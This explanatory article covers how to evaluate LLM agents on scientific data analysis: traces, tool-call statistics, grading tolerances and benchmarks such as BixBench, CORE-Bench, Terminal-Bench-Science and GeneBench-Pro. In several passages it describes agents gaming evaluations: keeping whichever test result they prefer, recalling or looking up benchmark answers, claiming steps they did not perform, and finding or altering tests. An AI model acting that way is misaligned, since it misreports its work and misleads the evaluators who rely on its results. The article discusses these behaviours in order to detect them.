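# Evaluating LLM agents on multi-step scientific data analysis: final answers, tool-use counts and execution traces

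## What happens when an agent analyses data, and what can be recorded

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling software tools and reading their results until it gives an answer. Researchers in biology, Earth science, chemistry and physics now give agents raw data files and ask for a finished result, such as the number of genes that respond to a drug or the trend in a region's surface temperature. Reaching that result takes a chain of steps, and at several of them a plausible but wrong choice changes the answer. Evaluators want to know how often the answers are right and whether the right answers came from sound analysis. They can examine the final answer, numbers computed from the run (such as how many tools the agent used), and the full record of the run.

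### The parts of an agent

On its own, a model responds to one prompt and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that it has no memory between calls and can request a tool but not run it. The software that does the rest is called the scaffold. It supplies the instructions and tools, runs whatever the model requests, feeds the result back, and decides when to stop. Many people call this software the "harness", or use the two words for different layers of it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the scaffold together, so the score reflects both.

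A tool call is one request by the model to run a named function, program or piece of code. The model writes the tool's name and its inputs (the arguments) in a fixed format, the scaffold runs it, and the result joins the text that the model reads next. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Earth-Agent*, write this loop down for an agent that analyses satellite data. Call the goal $g$, the agent's action at step $t$ $a_t$, and what it observes $o_t$. The history so far is

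$m_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$

and the model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the goal and that history: $a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid g, m_t)$.

Because each action is a random draw, two runs of the same task can take different routes. The formula does not include the true contents of the data files, and the model acts on what the tools return. If a file contains a spoiled sample and no tool call prints anything about it, the agent has no reason in its history to remove the sample.

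The trace is the full record of one run: instructions, reasoning text, tool calls, results and final answer. Other writers call it a transcript, a trajectory or a log.

### Why early mistakes travel

A common task in biology is to find the genes that are more or less active in treated samples than in untreated ones, the controls. Active genes produce RNA, so a sequencing machine reads millions of RNA fragments, and software matches each fragment to a gene. The result is a table of counts with a row for each gene and a column for each sample.

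*From bench to bytes* (Dawadi, Pokharel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for beginners, describes how an analyst processes the gene counts. First the analyst normalises them, because a sample that the machine read twice as deeply will show roughly twice the count for every gene. The simplest method divides each count by the sample's total and multiplies by a million, but a few extremely active genes can inflate the total and make all the others look less active than they are. The widely used package DESeq2 instead divides each gene's count in a sample by that gene's average over all samples, and uses the median of those ratios as the sample's scaling factor. The analyst then checks whether samples from the same group resemble each other, as they should. For this check, the analyst transforms the normalised counts again, for instance by taking logarithms, so that a few very active genes do not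 dominate the comparison.

Next the analyst tests each gene separately to see whether the groups differ by more than the variation within them would suggest. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing. If none of 20,000 genes responded to the treatment, about 1,000 would still pass a cut-off of 0.05 by chance. The last step before interpretation is therefore to adjust the p-values for the number of tests, usually by the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported genes.

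Each of these steps takes the previous step's output as given, so later steps can carry a mistake forward. An experiment that didn't involve AI shows how large the effect can be. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust principal component analysis for accurate outlier sample detection in RNA-Seq data*, compared six mice that lacked a certain gene in part of the brain with six that had it. Two of the twelve samples were outliers, one because somebody had left it in a freezer chamber for an hour and the other for unknown reasons. With both samples in the data, four versions of the analysis found between 2 and 14 genes whose activity differed between the groups. With both removed, the simplest version found 1,392.

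Removing outliers by default is risky, though, because dropping a sample that is odd for a real biological reason understates natural variation and can lead to false conclusions. Later choices also affect the result. When the same researchers dropped the outliers but added a score for RNA quality to the statistical model, the count fell to 6. *iSeqQC*, which describes a quality-control tool, acknowledges that there are no defined rules for checking a finished count table.

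A list of 14 genes looks as complete as a list of 1,392. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), which presents an agent system for this kind of work, also warns that a small early mistake can affect the whole analysis while the final result looks fine. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) uses the term "silent errors" for mistakes that leave the script running without warnings and the data well-formed.

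### A menu of tools, or one tool that runs anything

Some agents choose from a predefined set of tools. *Earth-Agent* has 104 named tools in five kits, including tools for vegetation indices, land surface temperature and trend detection. *HEPTAPOD* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2025) provides a set for particle physics. One of its tools runs the simulation program Pythia and takes the path of a configuration file, a number of events and an optional random seed. The scaffold checks that each input has the right type before anything runs, and the tool returns a short message with a status and the path of the output file.

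Other agents have one general tool that executes code, and they write the analysis themselves. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued early for this design in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. Code can use existing software packages, keep intermediate results in variables, and apply a sequence of operations to every input in one loop, whereas an agent choosing from a menu of tools would need a separate call each time.

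When an agent chooses from a menu of tools, the name of the call shows which operation it requested, but not whether the request made sense. Menzo and colleagues reserve named tools largely for recurring operations whose correctness a person should be able to judge from the call alone, and leave one-off work, such as an unusual plot, to generated code. They point out that a developer can validate a tool once, but someone has to check generated code on every run.

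Tool calls also become harder to count when the model writes code. In an example from *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a model must find the circumference of one shape and the area of another. This takes two calls if the model chooses tools from a menu, but only one if it runs a script containing both functions. When one function needs the result of another, the model in this set-up works out the intermediate value from its own knowledge and types it into the script, so the script contains a number that no earlier step in the run computed.

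### An invented example

The following case is invented, and real analyses are messier. An agent receives a table of gene counts and one question: how many genes differ between treated and control samples? The benchmark (the set of test tasks with their accepted answers) holds an expert's solution, which uses five tools in this order:

load, quality_check, normalise, test, adjust

This is the reference sequence. The invented *quality_check* tool scales the counts for its own comparison of the samples, so it can run before *normalise*. The expert's result, 412 genes, is the reference answer, and the benchmark accepts any number within 5% of it. That tolerance admits whole numbers from 392 to 432. The agent makes eight calls:

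load, summarise, normalise, test, test, adjust, plot, adjust

It never runs the quality check. It answers 405 and passes.

This one run leaves three kinds of record.

| Record | What it holds here | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 405 | Is the result close enough to the reference answer? |
| Trajectory statistics | 8 tool calls, 6 distinct tools, 4 of the expert's 5 tools | How much did the agent do, and how closely did its steps match the expert's? |
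| Trace | Every call with its inputs and results, any reasoning text, the answer | What did the agent do at each step, and did the answer come out of those steps? |

Judged only by its final answer, the run is a success. The trajectory statistics, which are numbers computed from the trace, show that the quality check is missing and that the agent called *test* and *adjust* twice each. They don't show why it repeated those calls. The first test may have stopped on a misspelt column name that the agent then fixed, which is ordinary debugging. Or both tests may have run properly with different statistical models, and the agent kept the result it liked better, which is a serious fault. The call counts are the same in both cases, but a reader of the trace can usually tell which happened, because the trace contains the error message or the first result. The trace also shows what *summarise* printed.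 If it printed the total count for each sample, the agent had at least a rough view of whether one sample was out of line.

A complete trace shows that the agent skipped the check, but somebody has to run the check to learn what it would have found. If all the samples were clean, the omission did not affect the result this time, although the agent had no grounds for assuming they were.

### What goes into a trace

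In practice, a trace is a list of events. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out a typical format, with one event each for the prompt, the model's thought, the tool call with its inputs, the result, and the reply. The call and its result share an identifier so a reader can match them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, adds metadata: timestamps, error codes, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls for keeping a record of the grading too, including what the grader received and decided, because the grader can also be wrong.

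An agent's reasoning text is available only for some models and set-ups. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems generally keep inputs, outputs and running data but record reasoning less consistently. Some software reconstructs the missing reasoning from the inputs and outputs, but evaluators should treat the result as an inference about the run, not as part of the record.

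The other gap is the data, because large intermediate files rarely fit into the text that a model reads. A tool such as the Pythia one returns a file path instead, so anyone verifying a step needs the file as well as the trace. Anthropic similarly separates the transcript from the outcome, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the gene example, an agent could write that it had removed a bad sample, and only the saved table would show whether it had.

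### How an accepted answer can be luck

Evaluators describe a run as right for the wrong reason when the benchmark accepts its answer although the analysis behind it is invalid. This can happen in at least five ways. Some of them produce accepted answers quite reliably on the test itself, so "luck" is a loose word for them. In all of them, the accepted answer is poor evidence that the agent could analyse the next data set.

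The agent can guess the answer. A number drawn at random from 0 to 20,000 would fall between 392 and 432 about once in 500 tries, so blind guessing is a small concern here. Guessing is a large concern when the task offers four options or the agent has a fair idea of what such experiments usually yield.

An agent can recall the answer from memory. Suppose the data came from a published paper whose summary mentions 412 genes, and that paper was in the model's training data. The agent may then report 412 regardless of what its own steps produced. *EpiBench* (2026), a set of tasks on the chemical marks that regulate genes, uses the term "literature prior" for a related habit, relying on general knowledge instead of what the supplied files show. Recall is hard to catch because it needs no tool call. The best clue is a mismatch between the number printed by the last step and the number in the answer.

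An agent might also look up the answer during the run, by finding the benchmark's solutions on the web or opening a results file that somebody forgot to delete. Because this happens during the run, a complete trace includes the search or the opened file.

Errors can also cancel in the final count. Suppose the skipped quality check left a spoiled sample in the data, and the extra noise hid 60 genes that differ. Suppose the agent's second *adjust* call also used a looser cut-off, which let in 53 genes that do not differ. The count is then 412 − 60 + 53 = 405, which is closer to the correct 412 than either error alone would have produced, even though 53 of the 405 genes are wrong. If the agent only has to report a count, the grader cannot detect this.

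Finally, a single wrong method can give an answer within the tolerance, which is needed because the results of sound analyses differ slightly with software versions and settings. For example, the agent might normalise by dividing each count by the sample's total. In a data set with no dominant genes, the result is close to that of the expert's method, and the answer of 405 passes. In samples where a few genes take up half the reads, the same method could give an answer that is far off.

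## Checking final answers on real data

Most benchmarks for data-analysis agents grade only the final answer. This takes few resources and works without any information about the scaffold or the tools. It requires a correct reference answer and a rule for which other answers count as matching it. In the invented gene example, 405 passed because the benchmark accepted answers within 5% of 412. With a 1% margin, the same run would have failed.

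### How graders match answers

An exact-match grader compares two strings, usually ignoring stray spaces and capitalization. It suits answers with only one accepted spelling, such as a database identifier, but it can reject a correct answer that is written differently. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from biology, geoscience, psychology and materials science. One defect was caused by a name in the singular where the benchmark needed the plural.

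Multiple choice removes disputes over format, because the grader only compares a letter. However, the options give the agent information. Suppose the options are 41, 412, 4,120 and 9,000 genes. An agent whose flawed analysis gives 300 will choose 412 as the nearest. An agent whose analysis gives 1,900 can see from the options that something has gone wrong, which it could not learn from a real data set.

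An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. It can accept 0.35 for 35%, or an older name for the same gene. It can also follow the reference too closely and reject a valid alternative. Tu and colleagues had five language models look for defects in another benchmark, BixBench. One model reported seven cases of this fault and the other four reported none, so it is unclear how common the fault is.

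Other benchmarks test the agent's output files. ScienceAgentBench uses a Python script to compare the agent's output with that of a reference program. Because files can contain more than a single number, testing them can help catch errors that cancel out in a total, as in the gene example. There, the agent missed 60 genes and wrongly included 53. If the task had required the list of genes, a script could have shown that the agent's 405 genes included only 352 of the expert's 412. The run would have failed a test that required 95% recall and 95% precision.

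A program that tests an agent's output file can contradict the task's instructions. One ScienceAgentBench task told the agent to save a list of drugs as SMILES strings, a text notation for molecular structure. The test script searched the file for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

### Numerical tolerance

For numerical answers, TerraBench, a benchmark for agents that analyse Earth-science data, sets the tolerance as follows:

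$\lambda = \max(\tau_{abs},\ \tau_{rel} \times |y|,\ \varepsilon)$

Here $y$ is the reference answer, $\tau_{abs}$ is an absolute tolerance in the units of the answer, $\tau_{rel}$ is a relative tolerance (a fraction of the reference answer), and $\varepsilon$ is a small floor. The margin is the largest of the three values. The relative part grows with the size of the reference answer, but it is zero when the reference answer is zero, as it might be for a region with no temperature trend. The other two parts then allow answers that are close to zero but not exactly zero.

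Call the agent's answer $\hat{y}$. The pass/fail score is 1 if $|\hat{y} - y| \le \lambda$ and 0 otherwise. For the partial score, the grader expresses the error as a number of tolerances, $n = |\hat{y} - y| / \lambda$. The score is 1 if $n$ is at most 1, and

$2^{-(n-1)}$

if $n$ is greater than 1. Each further tolerance of error halves the score.

For the reference answer of 412 with a relative tolerance of 5%, λ = 0.05 × 412 = 20.6, assuming the other two settings are smaller. An answer of 440 is off by 28, so it fails the pass/fail test. For the partial score, $n$ = 28 / 20.6 ≈ 1.36, so the answer scores $2^{-0.36}$ ≈ 0.78. An answer of about 453 would score 0.5, and one of about 474 would score 0.25.

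The partial score distinguishes near misses from large errors, but very different agents can have the same average. An agent that missed every reference answer by 1.36 tolerances would average 0.78 without passing a single task. Another could reach the same average by getting 78% of the tasks right and the rest badly wrong. The pass rate belongs beside the average because it distinguishes these two cases. The partial score also measures only distance from the reference answer, so an unsound method that lands close to it scores higher than a sound method that lands further away.

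Another problem with relative tolerances, which matters in Earth science, is that the error they allow depends on where the scale puts zero. A temperature of 300 kelvin is about 27 degrees Celsius, so a 5% tolerance allows an error of 15 degrees if the benchmark stores the answer in kelvin and about 1.3 degrees if it stores it in Celsius. An absolute tolerance makes more sense for quantities whose zero point is a matter of convention or lies far from any realistic value.

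The tolerance has to be wider than the spread among sound analyses and narrower than the shift that a mistake would cause. Suppose that different software versions move the count of 412 by up to 10 genes, and that skipping the quality check moves it by 15. A tolerance of 12 genes would separate the two cases, but the 5% tolerance accepts both. If skipping the check moved the count by only 6, no tolerance could detect the omission without also rejecting some sound analyses. Before releasing a task, benchmark builders can rerun the reference analysis with each plausible mistake and see which wrong answers would pass.

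### Correcting for guesses

On multiple-choice questions, some correct answers come from guessing. Suppose an agent knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$p = k + \dfrac{1-k}{m}$

and solving for $k$ gives the corrected score:

$k = \dfrac{mp - 1}{m - 1}$

With four options, correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 40% to 20% and an accuracy of 25% to zero. On a test of only 50 such questions, guessing gives 25% on average with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so even a score of 35% is weak evidence of skill.

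The formula assumes that an agent either knows the answer or guesses at random, but agents often have partial knowledge. An agent that rules out two of the four options on general knowledge and guesses between the other two will score about 50%. The formula converts that score to knowing a third of the answers, although the agent analysed nothing. The formula can also underestimate what an agent knows, because a flawed analysis may lead it to a wrong option that was written to look plausible. The agent then does worse than chance on the questions it does not know. A more informative baseline is the same model's score on the same questions without the data files, since that includes whatever the model can get from memory and plausible reasoning.

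### BixBench and its verified subset

BixBench is a widely used benchmark in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Mitchener, Laurent and colleagues introduced it in *BixBench* (2025), with more than 50 scenarios drawn from real analyses and nearly 300 questions about them. Later evaluators have used a version with 205 questions. The agent receives the data files, explores them, runs its own analysis and gives a short answer. Depending on the question, the grader uses exact match, a numerical range or an LLM judge.

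In the first results, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 17% of the open questions correctly and did no better than random guessing on the multiple-choice versions. An agent that knew 17% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest would score about 38%, compared with 25% from guessing alone. One possible explanation for the lower multiple-choice scores is that wrong analyses led the agents to wrong options.

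By February 2026, scores on the full set had risen considerably but still looked mediocre. Phylo tested its biology agent, Biomni Lab, against three others. Its *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) puts the original accuracy at about 21% instead of 17%, and reports 52.2% for Biomni Lab. Phylo thought this result did not match its users' experience, so it examined the questions that agents had got wrong. Some errors were real, such as confusing genes that had become more active with genes that had become less active. In other cases, the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong. For example, some reference analyses ran DESeq2 on normalised data, although the package expects raw counts.

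Phylo then made a smaller set, BixBench-Verified-50. Its staff sampled questions from the full benchmark, removed some of the faulty ones, and rewrote others or corrected their answers with the help of domain experts. The same four agents did much better on the resulting 50 questions:

| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified subset | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
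| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

The company behind the leading agent therefore also chose and edited the questions. People who study their own agent's failures will most readily notice the questions where that agent gave a defensible answer. The results show only limited evidence of such a bias, because Edison Analysis, a competitor, gained almost as much as Biomni Lab. The two general-purpose agents gained less, which could mean that the specialised agents had been losing more points to faulty questions, or that the selection happened to suit them.

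Phylo takes the jump to confirm that a meaningful part of the earlier failures came from the benchmark. That is very likely true, but the jump doesn't measure how large that part was, because the two columns cover different sets of questions. Experts revised 17 of the 50 questions. Going from wrong to right on all 17 would have added only 34 points to an agent's score. Biomni Lab and Edison Analysis both gained more than that, so at least a little of their rise must come from an easier mix of questions or from chance. Phylo doesn't report a test of the same agents on the same 50 questions in both the old and the new wording, which would isolate the effect of the revisions.

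Rewriting a question can also change what it tests. One question originally did not say that the statistical model should adjust for the patients' sex. Once the question states this requirement, a correct answer shows that the agent can follow the instruction, but not that it would have thought to make the adjustment itself. Phylo was aware of this risk and says it did not rewrite questions where a competent expert should be able to fill in the details. Deciding which questions meet that standard takes judgement, and a stricter or looser reading would give a different score.

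A score "on BixBench" therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies which questions and reference answers were used. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* gives scores for its agent system of 82.4% with Kimi-K2.6 as the underlying model, 79.0% with GPT-5.4 and 77.0% with DeepSeek-V4, and links to its own data set, Bixbench-Verify. A reader would need to check that the questions and reference answers were the same before treating the difference between 52.2% and 82.4% as progress in agents.

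### What was wrong with the questions

Tu and colleagues split the revisions to the 17 questions into 24 issues, each of which could be fixed separately. They attributed 21 to the instructions and 3 to the reference analysis. Four of the paper's six authors list Phylo as an affiliation, so this is not a fully independent check on the subset. Under the paper's auditing rules, any issue that could fit either category is also assigned to the instructions, which probably raises the count of 21. The individual issues are more persuasive than the total because readers can judge them directly.

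One question was about "benign" genetic variants but did not specify whether to include those labelled "likely benign". Another required an enrichment analysis, which tests whether the genes that changed belong unusually often to a known biological pathway. The question did not specify which of two common methods to use, and they can give different results. One counts how many genes past a cut-off belong to the pathway, and the other ranks all the genes and looks for pathway members near the top or bottom.

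A third question asked for the average density of certain sites along an animal's chromosomes, but it did not specify what statisticians call the estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Suppose one chromosome has 200 sites over 100 units of length and another has 90 sites over 10 units. Dividing all the sites by all the length gives 290 / 110, or about 2.6 per unit. Averaging the two chromosomes' densities, 2 and 9, gives 5.5. Both are average densities, and they are too far apart for any reasonable tolerance to cover both.

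The reference analyses had three faults of a different sort. One reference program treated a gene as protein-coding when it is not. Another analysis gave the wrong expected answer because it did not correct for batches, the groups in which a laboratory processes its samples. The third was inconsistent about its significance cut-offs, including whether they applied to raw or adjusted p-values.

The experts who revised the subset also left one problem in place. The reference program for one question drops two samples, although this step isn't in the instructions. There may well have been a good reason to drop them, since the mouse experiment described earlier showed that two bad samples can hide more than a thousand genes. But an agent that keeps all the samples, as the question appears to require, will get a different list of genes and fail. It will also fail if it examines the samples and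 removes a different one.

Tu and colleagues found this problem with BenchGuard, their automated auditor, which prompts a language model to look for contradictions among the instructions, the reference program, the grading script and the description of the computing environment. Between them, five models exactly identified 20 of the 24 known issues, while the best single model identified 13. The whole audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15. The models produced 383 findings in total, many of them duplicates or minor warnings, so a person still has to sort the real defects from the rest.

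The same method found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed, 7 of them in the instructions. The tasks had already passed several rounds of review, including checks by nine subject experts. One task told the agent to use heart recordings sampled 1,000 times a second, while the reference program read a different file, sampled 100 times a second. Another confused a correlation coefficient with its square (0.8 and 0.64, for example). The researchers suggest that people who have just written a solution find it hard to see which of their choices the instructions leave out. This would explain why so many defects are in the instructions, and why another review by the same people helps less than one might hope.

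With real data, the reference answer always comes from somebody's analysis, and some questions have several defensible answers. Simulated data avoid part of this problem because the researchers who generate them know what they put in.

### When strict grading hides ability

The best-known correction of this kind concerns CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher at the company then found that the grader had rejected 96.12 where the reference answer was 96.124991…, a difference of about 0.005%. With a relative tolerance of 0.1%, the grader would have accepted it. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After corrections and a change of scaffold, the score rose to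 95%.

Corrected grading accounted for the smaller part of that rise. Sayash Kapoor, one of the creators of CORE-Bench, reported the two steps separately in December 2025. Moving the model from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. The 17-point grading error was still large, since it made the model appear to fail about a fifth of a benchmark it had nearly solved.

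Both this correction and Phylo's began with answers that the grader had rejected. Reviewing only rejected answers can only raise scores, because it misses bad answers that the grader accepted. To find accepted answers that rest on invalid analysis, evaluators have to examine the successes just as carefully, and they have less reason to do so when the agent is their own. Corrections to the benchmark itself can also lower scores. Tu and colleagues note that when other researchers corrected ScienceAgentBench, some scores went up and others went down.

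### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science, a newer benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, uses file tests for every task. Working scientists contribute tasks from their own research, and the tests check the analyses, simulations, proofs, code or data files that the agent has to produce. Version 0.1 has 70 tasks: 19 from the life sciences, 17 from the physical sciences, 8 from the Earth sciences and 26 from mathematics and engineering. Some of the mathematics and engineering tasks, such as proving a theorem, involve no data, so the overall score is only a rough guide to how well an agent analyzes data.

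In one of the Earth-science tasks, the agent must classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain, using satellite images from the melt season. The agent receives the written protocol that experts use to label such lakes. This removes much of the ambiguity that affected BixBench, but it also means the agent does not have to work out the criteria itself.

Contributors submitted 920 task proposals for the benchmark, reviewers approved 464, and 70 tasks made it into the release. *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a page by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark with a grant, describes the checks. A senior reviewer compares the instructions with the tests, and the team checks for shortcuts by running an agent that tries to cheat. Grading takes place in a separate environment from the agent's, which makes it harder for the agent to find or alter the tests.

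Reviewers also rejected tasks that the leading systems could already solve easily. This selection partly explains the low initial scores, which reflect the difficulty of the chosen tasks more than that of science in general. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code had the highest score, 30.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 22.4%, and several other models resolved fewer than one task in ten.

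The ranking soon changed in Snorkel AI's later table, which includes models released up to September 22. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%. GPT-6 Astra passed 59.6% of its attempts at the life-science tasks and 79.2% at the Earth-science tasks, although the Earth-science figure is based on only eight tasks.

The table gives a margin of 3.2 points either side of the 68.1%. Each model makes three attempts at each of the 70 tasks, and the margin matches the standard error for 210 independent attempts ($\sqrt{0.681 \times 0.319 / 210}$ ≈ 0.032). But three attempts at one task are not independent, since a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. If all three attempts always had the same result, there would effectively be only 70 observations, and the standard error would be 5.6 points. The true uncertainty about how the model would do on other tasks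 of this kind is somewhere between 3.2 and 5.6 points. A lead of five points, such as GPT-6 Astra's over Opus 5.5, could easily be due to chance.

Published scores for the same model also differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra, while Snorkel AI reports 68.1%, a difference within the noise. For Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI reports 52.6% and Snorkel AI 40%, a gap less likely to be due to chance. Their scores for Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 are identical. Some of the gap for Fable 5.1 may come from the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends on reasoning. OpenAI reports the best score at any setting, whereas Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.1 only at the maximum. More effort does not always give a better result, and picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the reported score slightly.

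OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. It scored 9 points higher on this benchmark than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, also places OpenAI first on the benchmark. Adding 9 points to the two published scores for GPT-6 Astra gives about 74% or 77% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

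At that level, roughly 50 of 210 attempts still fail, so defects in the tasks matter much more than they did when the best model failed 147. Tu and colleagues confirmed defects in 12 of the 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench. The same rate here would affect about 8 of the 70 tasks, or 25 attempts. The stricter review should have kept the number lower, and not every defect makes a good answer fail. But as agents get closer to a perfect score, evaluators have to check a larger share of the remaining failures by hand before blaming the agent.

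## Tests on simulated or altered data, where the right path is known

Benchmark builders who simulate their data can adjust it until every plausible mistake leads to a clearly wrong answer. A correct answer is then good evidence of a sound analysis.

OpenAI released a benchmark of this kind, GeneBench-Pro, on June 30, 2026. It has 129 problems, most of them in genetics (Li and Ho, 2026). For each problem, the agent receives data files, standard scientific software and a short prompt, and has no internet access. The prompt defines the quantity to estimate, and the agent chooses the method.

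### How OpenAI builds the problems

Li and Ho chose simulation because a long analysis of real data involves many choices on which experts could reasonably differ. Suppose a competent analyst has a 10% chance at each of six steps of making a sound choice that the benchmark's builders did not foresee, and any such choice changes the answer. The analyst would then match the reference answer only $0.9^6$ ≈ 53% of the time. Adding steps would lower the pass rate further, and the benchmark would look difficult for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

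The builders base each problem on a type of analysis that is common in the literature, but avoid textbook examples that a model might have memorised. They write a program that generates the data, including its faults. They take the reference answer from a correct analysis of the generated files rather than from the program's settings, because the two can differ by chance. For example, if a program simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and gets 54 heads, a correct analysis of the tosses gives an estimate of 54%, even though the program's setting was 50%.

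Each problem has 3 to 13 decision points, with a median of 6. The rule for counting them comes from *GeneBench* (2026), by Li and Ho, which presented an earlier version with 103 problems. A decision counts only if a careful analyst could settle it from the files and the wrong choice would substantially change the later analysis or the answer. Routine file handling doesn't count, and several checks that together make one correction count once.

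The builders then run ablations, repeating the analysis with a step left out or done wrongly. Each wrong version has to miss the reference answer by a clear margin. Small differences in judgement, such as a slightly higher or lower quality cut-off, have to leave the result within the tolerance. The builders also test draft problems on current models and check the traces for leaked answers and unintended routes to the solution. They want agents to fail at several decision points, since a problem where every agent fails at the same step mostly tests that step.

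These checks cover only the mistakes that the builders thought of or saw in the trial runs, so other mistakes could still produce an accepted answer.

The standard prompt also tells the agent that the data came from a real experiment and that the quality of its reasoning will affect its grade. In fact, the data are simulated and the grade doesn't depend on the reasoning. The warning may make agents more careful than they would be with an ordinary request, and Li and Ho don't report scores without it.

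### The DRX1 problem

One of the ten public problems is about screening for a recessive disease, which a child has only if they inherit a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. People with one faulty copy are carriers and are usually healthy. If both parents are carriers, each child has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro Case Study* (2026) gives the full solution to the problem, which uses an invented disease gene called DRX1.

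The prompt describes a person of African ancestry who has tested negative and whose partner comes from a list of 500 people. The test misses some carriers, so the person could still be one. The agent must report five numbers: the carrier frequencies among screened adults of African and of European ancestry, the chance that this person is a carrier despite the negative result, the carrier frequency among possible partners, and the risk that the couple's child will have the disease.

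The agent first has to turn 13,196 rows of laboratory measurements into a list of people who test positive. A faulty copy can be a small sequence change, a deletion, or an old inherited version that shows up as two markers on the same chromosome. The two markers together indicate one faulty copy, so an agent that counts them separately will count some people twice. Deletions are harder to identify because similar DNA elsewhere in the genome can produce a false signal. A score in the data distinguishes most false signals from real deletions.

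Next, the agent estimates the test's error rates from 2,320 control samples whose true status is known. For each type of faulty copy $k$, the share of people who test positive is

$q_k = p_k s_k + (1 - P) f_k$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who carry that type, $s_k$ is the share of those carriers that the test detects, $P$ is the share of people who carry any type, and $f_k$ is the false-positive rate. The agent knows $q_k$, $s_k$ and $f_k$, and solves for $p_k$.

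Among the 400 screened adults of African ancestry, 31 test positive for the deletion, so the share testing positive is $q$ = 0.0775. The test detects 52% of carriers in this group and wrongly flags 5% of non-carriers. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated carrier share of $p$ = 0.0625, or about 25 people. In the simulation, 18 of the 31 positives were false, and the test missed 11 of the 24 real carriers.

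Adding the three types gives a carrier frequency of 10.0% for African ancestry and 7.7% for European ancestry. The simulation included 32 carriers among the 400 adults of European ancestry, or 8.0%. The tolerance is 0.2 percentage points, so an agent that reported the true figure would fail, because grading is based on what can be determined from the files.

The remaining risk after a negative test is the share of people who are carriers and test negative, divided by the share of all people who test negative. Since 11% of the group tests positive, this is

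$\dfrac{0.0275 \times 0.092 + 0.0625 \times 0.480 + 0.0102 \times 0.267}{1 - 0.11} \approx 0.0396$

The middle term, for missed deletions, contributes most of the risk. An agent that used one average detection rate for all three types would get 0.0302.

Only 179 of the 500 possible partners have completed the test, and some kinds of partner are much more likely to have completed it than others. The reference analysis divides all 500 into 16 groups by ancestry, family history, clinic site and collection period. It estimates the carrier frequency in each group and weights each estimate by the group's share of the 500, which gives an overall frequency of 0.2792. The risk to a child is then 0.25 × 0.0396 × 0.2792 ≈ 0.00277, or about 1 in 360.

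OpenAI ran 29 wrong versions of this analysis, including combinations of mistakes, and all 29 fail. The table shows six of them.

| Mistake | Remaining risk (accepted: 0.0396 ± 0.0005) | Partner frequency (0.2792 ± 0.003) | Risk to child (0.00277 ± 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count false deletion signals as deletions | 0.0560 | 0.2233 | 0.00312 |
| Ignore false positives | 0.0863 | 0.3257 | 0.00703 |
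| Ignore missed deletions | 0.0059 | 0.2031 | 0.00030 |
| Ignore the collection period | 0.0396 | 0.1414 | 0.00140 |
| Use only the tested partners | 0.0396 | 0.2744 | 0.00272 |
| Demand too much evidence for a deletion | 0.0532 | 0.2151 | 0.00286 |

The last two mistakes still give a value for the risk to the child that the grader accepts. So does adjusting the partner frequency for ancestry alone, which gives 0.00270. If OpenAI had graded only the final number, three of the 29 wrong analyses would have passed. In the last row, one error makes the remaining risk about 34% too high and another makes the partner frequency 23% too low, so the errors nearly cancel when the two values are multiplied. The grader rejects this analysis because it also checks the intermediate numbers.

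Tolerances also need to be tight. An agent that skipped the correction for test errors would report a carrier frequency of 11.0% for African ancestry. False positives and missed carriers roughly balance, so a grader with a tolerance of 10% of the reference answer would have accepted that figure.

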